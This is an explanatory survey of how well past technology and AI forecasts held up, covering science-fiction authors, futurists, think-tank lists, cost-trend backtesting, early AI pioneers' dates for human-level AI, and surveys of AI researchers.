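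Graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years and left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages.

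| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky rounds the hit rates to about half for Asimov, a similar rate for Clarke and nearer 35% for Heinlein. If ambiguous predictions count as misses, the rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

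Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. He wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so one of those predictions had to be right and the other wrong.

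Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke hard to judge but fairly solid, and Heinlein unserious. He admitted that he had no benchmark for "fine" and judged by how hard the predictions seemed when he read them. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that such claims are hopeless. Being right half the time was good enough for his purpose, because such a large claim deserves attention even if it has only an even chance of being right.

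The hit rates depend heavily on interpretation. Only 18 of the graded predictions were difficult, concerned technology alone, and had clear dates set by their authors. Of these, Asimov got five of six right, Clarke got six of eleven, and Heinlein got his only one wrong.

### A harsher review

The blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that every one had a poor record. Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Most of what Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt wrote was too vague to score. Luu found only a few gradable predictions by Buckminster Fuller, and all of them were wrong.

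For contrast, Luu added some people remembered for good predictions, but conceded that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. Caplan took the other side of people's bad bets and made very conservative predictions, much as Gilbert could have beaten Finley by always predicting "no tornado".

Some of the disagreement comes from the samples. Luu graded people known for their predictions, who often applied one big idea (exponential growth, quantum mechanics, environmental collapse) to every subject, while Arb graded predictions novelists made in passing. Credit for obvious predictions explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Removing the predictions Arb rated as easy makes Heinlein's record much worse but slightly improves those of the other two novelists.

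Karnofsky and Luu also used track records to answer different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can foresee anything at all 50 years out, and an accuracy rate near half on detailed predictions suggests that they can. Luu asked which methods to trust today, and a futurist who is right half the time is not much help with that unless readers can tell which predictions to believe. Luu concluded that the better predictors knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors, but this conclusion rests on a handful of people whom Luu already remembered as successful.

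### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted accelerating technological progress since 1990, is the clearest example of how much the strictness of grading affects a forecaster's score. Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who reported that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Kurzweil's score is 86% with those near misses and 78% without them. The futurist blog Hinesight also gives the 78% figure, saying Kurzweil claimed that share as fully right and only 3% as wrong.

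Other graders came to very different results. Karnofsky cites two projects that checked predictions Kurzweil made in 1999.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 78% correct, 86% with near misses |
| Project of 2013 | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Follow-up of 2020 | Made in 1999 about 2019 | 52% flatly false; false or weakly false ones outnumbered true ones almost 3 to 1 |
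| Luu | The Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited | 7% correct |

Credit for being a year or two late accounts for only eight percentage points of the gap. Most of it must come from which predictions each grader used and how generously they read them. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up" both his evidence and his results. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

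The gradings from 2013 and 2020 are the most informative of the four because they cover one set of forecasts with known target years and weren't done by Kurzweil himself. He was roughly half right after ten years and about a quarter right after twenty. Karnofsky rates this between "mediocre" and "fine", while Luu stresses that Kurzweil kept using the same method after most of his checkable predictions had failed.

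### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

Professional forecasters have left better material to score, because some of them published long lists. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the scale they used, which ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did.

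The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications passed, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that these trends continued.

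In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who had projected the past pace of change would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics. This is consistent with the 80% figure, because a forecast like "pervasive business use of computers" comes true however far progress exceeds it. The figure shows that Kahn and Wiener picked the right direction in computing, but not that they foresaw how fast it would go.

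Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book is evidence against that. It gives 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities of 17 to 83%. They must therefore have put the first hundred above 83%. If they had given each of those a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

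But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Karnofsky points out that a person can be far too sure of a set of predictions and still have chosen interesting ones, nearly half of which come true.

### Grading the date as well as the event

Albright's experts judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also graded the timing. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

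A team working for the American defence department checked 310 technology forecasts and then extended the work. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the extension covered 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which analysts could verify 1,055. In the first study, only two of nine attributes, the forecasting method and the horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Forecasts based on numerical trends had the most accurate timing. Expert panels produced the most forecasts of events that did happen, though often at the wrong time.

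Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 such forecasts from 16 reports on subjects from farming to spaceflight, and found that 152 (35%) had succeeded. This time, accuracy didn't fall as forecasts reached further ahead. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

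The 30% rule may have hidden a decline in accuracy, because the error it allows grows with the length of the forecast. A two-year forecast can miss by about seven months, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years in either direction. Under the rule, a forecast also counts as a failure if the technology arrives too early, although a planner who wanted a technology by 2000 and got it in 1990 would be unlikely to consider the forecast a failure.

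Mullins found large differences in accuracy between methods, from 48% for quantitative trends down to 16% for expert opinion. But almost all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the 16% mostly reflects that report's accuracy. The three reports that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% for a farming forecast to 68% for a NASA study, a wider spread than the one between methods. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

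### Soldiers' forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure for military technology: 81 forecasts about 2020 had a mean score of 0.76, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The forecasts came from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields, giving 637 ratings in total. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by adopting the prevailing view, with extra weight for the most knowledgeable raters and for clear published evidence, rather than simply averaging the ratings.

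Forecasts about sensing, command systems and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for those about vehicles, armour and weapons with physical effects. The difference matches Albright's finding that information technology was easier to foresee. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are far from obvious.

The gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts probably has more to do with the scoring rules than with the skill of military writers. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if any developed country had built and tested a working system, if a company offered it for sale, or if an army used it experimentally. The system didn't have to be widely adopted, and it could arrive at any time up to 2020. If a writer in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020 and engineers finished it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast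 as entirely true. It would fail under the 30% rule, because the window would open only around 2013.

They also converted cautious statements into definite ones, so a writer who said that a technology might be available "if sufficient progress is made" got the same credit as one who promised it. They report two even more generous measures, by which 81% of the forecasts were at least half true and 89% pointed to a promising direction for research. Under the second measure, a forecast can count as correct even if nobody has built the technology.

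| Study | Forecasts graded | Horizon | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average expert rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Mostly under 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

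Two of these studies graded Kahn and Wiener's book. Albright's experts judged about 45% of its 100 forecasts correct, and Mullins found that 12 of the 32 she could check (37.5%) were correct.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser hoped to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. He was pessimistic about learning this from old forecasts, most of which he found couldn't be used for that purpose.

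Many old technology forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Even clear forecasts may be impossible to check if nobody kept the relevant statistics. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that her team had already accepted as specific enough.

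Hardly any old forecasts include probabilities, so almost none can be given a Brier score or tested for calibration. Baselines are also rare. Nobody in 1967 polled ordinary engineers about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, so there is no way to tell whether 45% beat the common opinion of the time. Kott and Perconti describe a small exception, a 1981 study of mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in twenty.

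Graders also know how things turned out, so they can read later inventions into a forecast. Readers who own a smartphone will recognise it in Asimov's remark about telephone screens more easily than readers in 1964 could have imagined it. Nostradamus's translators do the same with his verses, to a greater degree. Mullins's team had the reverse problem with the 1964 RAND report, which predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. Armies had used the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast.

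Graders can score only the forecasts they can still find, which are more likely to come from famous books kept in libraries than from internal memos that were thrown away. They also drop forecasts that are too vague, which removes the worst-written ones and possibly the worst-reasoned ones. Kott and Perconti note that their own study, like the field generally, leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster could get every item right and still miss the most important invention of the period.

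### Testing trends on past data

Statisticians can avoid several of these problems by making the forecasts themselves. They take a long series of past costs, hide the data after a certain year, apply a mechanical rule to the rest and compare the resulting forecasts with the hidden data. They repeat this for every possible starting year and for many technologies. This procedure, called backtesting or hindcasting, produces forecasts that scorers can't interpret generously, and the rule can assign a probability to every outcome.

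Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows in proportion to e^(gt) and cost is proportional to production^(−b), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law.

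Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. A bad year leaves the technology more expensive than expected in every later year as well. The best forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's cost and adds τ times the average yearly change in the past. If m past changes went into that average and the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, then

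variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the variance comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. That error repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the number of years of past data, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the variance than all the future shocks combined.

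Suppose that over ten years a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year, with K = 0.1, or shocks of roughly 10%. Setting today's cost at 100 and treating K as known, the formula gives these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 73–111 |
| 10 | 35 | 15–84 |
| 20 | 12 | 3–55 |

After twenty years, the top of the range is about twenty times the bottom, even though the trend never changed. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next, which widens the ranges further. On historical data for 66 technologies, the errors at different horizons fit the predicted distribution well. Forecasters can use this result to judge how uncertain to be at each horizon, which they can't do with the graded lists.

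It applies only to quantities that people have measured for years, such as the price of a solar panel. There is no such series for a "high-IQ machine." Abandoned inventions are missing here too, because they were not around long enough to have one.

Where a series does exist, the rules have done better than specialists. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts that models produced from the data available at the time. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost more often. For almost every technology, both sets of forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall. The researchers thought this was probably because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector, which made its past costs a poor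 guide to how fast later costs would fall.

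## Published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

Since the 1950s, people have named dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine with roughly a person's mental abilities across the board. No such machine has ever been sold, so forecasters have no cost curve to extend, and they have mostly relied on their own judgement. Many of the dates have passed without such a machine, and the most quotable misses have given AI researchers a reputation as hopeless forecasters. But some of the quotations are more reliable than others, and most researchers of the early decades published no date at all.

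### What the pioneers wrote

The proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI research got its name, set out a two-month study by ten people. The organisers would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, according to the excerpt in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". This prediction covered only that summer's work. It gave no date for human-level AI and didn't define a significant advance. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

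Herbert Simon, another pioneer, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion" and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon's most quoted line dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This claim about what machines could do was wrong by a wide margin in 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage divides labour between people and machines by comparative advantage, with people keeping jobs that need face-to-face contact or flexible handling of rough surroundings. This reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage determines who does a job when both sides could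 do it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, and people could likewise keep some of the work even if Simon's machines could do all of it.

The mathematician I. J. Good published several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. His next two guesses were about something beyond human level. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. The three guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Good was more careful than most, since he usually gave a range, but both ranges had ended by 2004.

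Marvin Minsky's record is less clear. In 1961 he said that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence", which cannot turn out to be wrong because he said only "may". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A better-known forecast appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, who reported that Minsky told him "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.

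Minsky denied having said what *Life* quoted, wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s still called the quotation "made up". Errors elsewhere in the article give some reason to believe him. Its writer, Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot he was describing. He also thought Shakey could work on the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like it before 1977. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to hold against Minsky, but he did make the 1967 forecast, which failed.

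### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered them by searching the literature. The collection is a broader sample of AI predictions than a few famous quotations.

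Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if the source was a poll. If someone had dated only a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to convert because they might mean a deadline or a range. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reworking of the collection by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be coded as dates 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. The median moved only from 2030 to 2037, so the coding method matters more for single entries than for the whole collection.

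Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly because people learn good judgement on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback for decades. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a known amount of work, from progress by "insight", which needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows which idea is missing. Forecasters who expect AI once computers match the brain's processing power assume that only grind remains, and many in the collection never defended that assumption.

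The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters, one of which is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (−0.017).

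The data gave more support to the other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

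The comparison with past failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range. A new prediction that human-level AI is twenty years away will also resemble the failed ones, whether or not it turns out to be right.

Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks the missing idea has a 3.4% chance of being found in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so her median forecast is twenty years away in both 1960 and 1990. She should gradually lower her 3.4% estimate, because it implies only an 18% chance that the idea would still be missing after fifty years. But the clustering of forecasts around twenty years isn't enough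 to tell whether forecasters reason this way or have the motive that Armstrong and Sotala describe, which is to pick a date near enough to make the work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them before they retire.

### The misread column

The claim about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) that eight columns recorded how each person had reached their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. It marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper. Both men agreed that the finding rested on an error.

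"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had therefore found that predictions resting on unexplained authority looked much like the rest. Five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, but they made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they don't explain the whole resemblance. Grace thought that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and that another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons.

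Armstrong then supplied new figures, with the forecasters sorted by what they did. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically towards general, human-level systems.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages in the middle column fit counts of 7 out of 13, 6 out of 22, 7 out of 15 and 1 out of 8. On those counts, if AGI researchers and other AI researchers made the same kind of predictions, a gap between their percentages at least this large and in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

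It is also plausible that AGI researchers would give earlier dates, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection shifts experts' dates by decades. The correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than anyone else, but neither it nor the selection effect shows whose dates are more accurate.

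*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, still repeats the withdrawn finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". It doesn't mention the correction, made ten years earlier, although it does warn elsewhere that the 15-to-25-year pattern comes from a limited dataset. Language models did the primary drafting of the report and human researchers checked the facts, but the error remained.

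### Five famous cases

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also repeated the claim about experts, two years before Grace's correction. Most of their paper is case studies of five predictions, including Kurzweil's. They judged the Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate but thought it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1956, because it came from the people who knew most about the subject.

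The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no such standing when he attacked the AI methods of the 1960s, yet Armstrong and colleagues found him very prescient. They thought he might have improved the field if he had antagonised its researchers less. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but came to think that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had barely responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

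The other two cases are less like forecasts. John Searle's "Chinese Room" is a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Armstrong and colleagues extracted some testable predictions from it, mostly criticisms of the AI of Searle's day. Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain dangerous behaviours. Armstrong and colleagues thought his argument worked much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

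Famous cases can't show how often outsiders predicted AI progress better than insiders. Dreyfus is well known partly because he turned out to be right. The librarian Mortimer Taube, who is far less well known, published another attack on AI four years before Dreyfus's report. He argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have, but machine translation is now routine.

### What other researchers expected

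Muehlhauser wanted to know whether early AI researchers as a group were as overoptimistic as Simon and Minsky. He thinks hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but most early publications on AI contain nothing about how fast the field would advance, and sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computers was almost completely false. When Minsky then offered bets on what an existing IBM computer might do with the right program, Pierce called them "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

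The best evidence about the wider group is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in *Nature* in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, he wrote little about the method and may not have run the poll himself. Muehlhauser takes the results from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues' *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973): 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. These figures don't fit AI Impacts' summary that almost all expected a wait of over 20 years. Perhaps the summary means that few people chose an answer shorter than 20 years.

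Grace (2015) stressed in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost every later survey, and that nearly three quarters of the respondents could still be right. The fifty years ran out in 2022, so now only the 42% who said it would take longer can still be right. The median may overstate how cautious the respondents were, because the poll seems to have offered only five answers, and someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

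The 1972 poll suggests that the famous quotations were unrepresentative, at least for that year. Grace counts 63 respondents in the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI collection. Armstrong's coding recorded only the poll's median, which gave it the same weight as a single magazine article. Grace found that someone had accidentally entered the poll twice, which doubled its weight. After AI Impacts removed polls and duplicates, the six earliest public predictions in its version all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the collection's median. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would be only 1.6%.

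One explanation is that optimists make more public predictions. When AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar people, the survey dates were about a decade later, though the groups were small and only roughly matched. Researchers may also have changed their minds by 1972, after sixteen years of finding the problem harder than they had hoped. The poll can't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

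Long forecasts can also be convenient. Powell (2023) describes a 1972 conference at Lake Como where researchers including Michie and McCarthy predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them until machines became more capable. They claimed it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society, which Powell considers disingenuous.

The later predictions in the collection are no more representative than the early ones. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolations of computer power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks, so its disappointments are weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' version, 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists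 that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different predictions.

### Catalogues of missed deadlines

Websites and articles now list AI deadlines that have passed, often starting with Simon's. These lists are useful for checking a particular person's record if the quotation is genuine and complete. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because their compilers look for failures and don't count the forecasts they leave out.

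Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast that it will arrive by some date can only be wrong or still open, so even a complete list of forecasts could not yet show that any were right. Some can already be shown to be wrong, such as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Sarma and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that nobody can evaluate track records on AGI because it has not arrived.

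Suppose people publish 80 forecasts of human-level AI, two naming each year from 2015 to 2054. By the end of 2025, 22 have failed and 58 are still open. If human-level AI then arrives in 2035, 22 of the open forecasts will be within five years of the right date. If it arrives in 2100, all 80 will have been far too early. A catalogue compiled at the end of 2025 would contain the same 22 failures in both cases. The real collection has a similar problem, because the median date in Armstrong's coding is 2030, so at least half of its predictions are still open.

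Lists of missed deadlines also leave out people who underestimated AI. Taube was wrong about machine translation, but he set no deadline, so his mistake would never appear on such a list.

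## Surveys of AI researchers compared with outcomes

Survey organisers put the same questions to everyone in a defined group, so they can reach researchers who would never have published a forecast. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Most of the questions concern the distant future, but respondents in each round also predict when AI will be able to do narrow tasks such as translating text, and a few of the predicted dates have passed.

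### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 21% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round of the survey, which drew on six conferences and journals. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fourth round's main results.

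| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The later questionnaires included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

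The response rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the people who answered may not resemble those who didn't. Grace defends the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

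Those checks cover only characteristics that the organisers could look up, such as gender and country of study, so they can't rule out differences of opinion between researchers who share those characteristics. Staff at the leading AI companies are the people most likely to have seen unreleased systems. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round think it probably underrepresents them, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

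### From three numbers to one curve

Each date in the table is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. These dates are often called medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the number of years until each. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. Analysts then fit a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, through each person's three points to get a probability for every year, and average these probabilities across respondents year by year.

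Suppose three researchers see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030, 2045 and 2120 respectively. Those dates average 2065. If they put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average probability for that year is 50%, so the method gives 2045. One very distant date therefore can't make the result decades later.

The method is much less stable where the average curve is nearly flat. If a curve climbs only from 48% in 2095 to 50% in 2116, and everyone becomes two percentage points more confident, the reported date moves 21 years earlier. This may partly explain why the date for full automation varies so much in the table, since many respondents consider it very distant.

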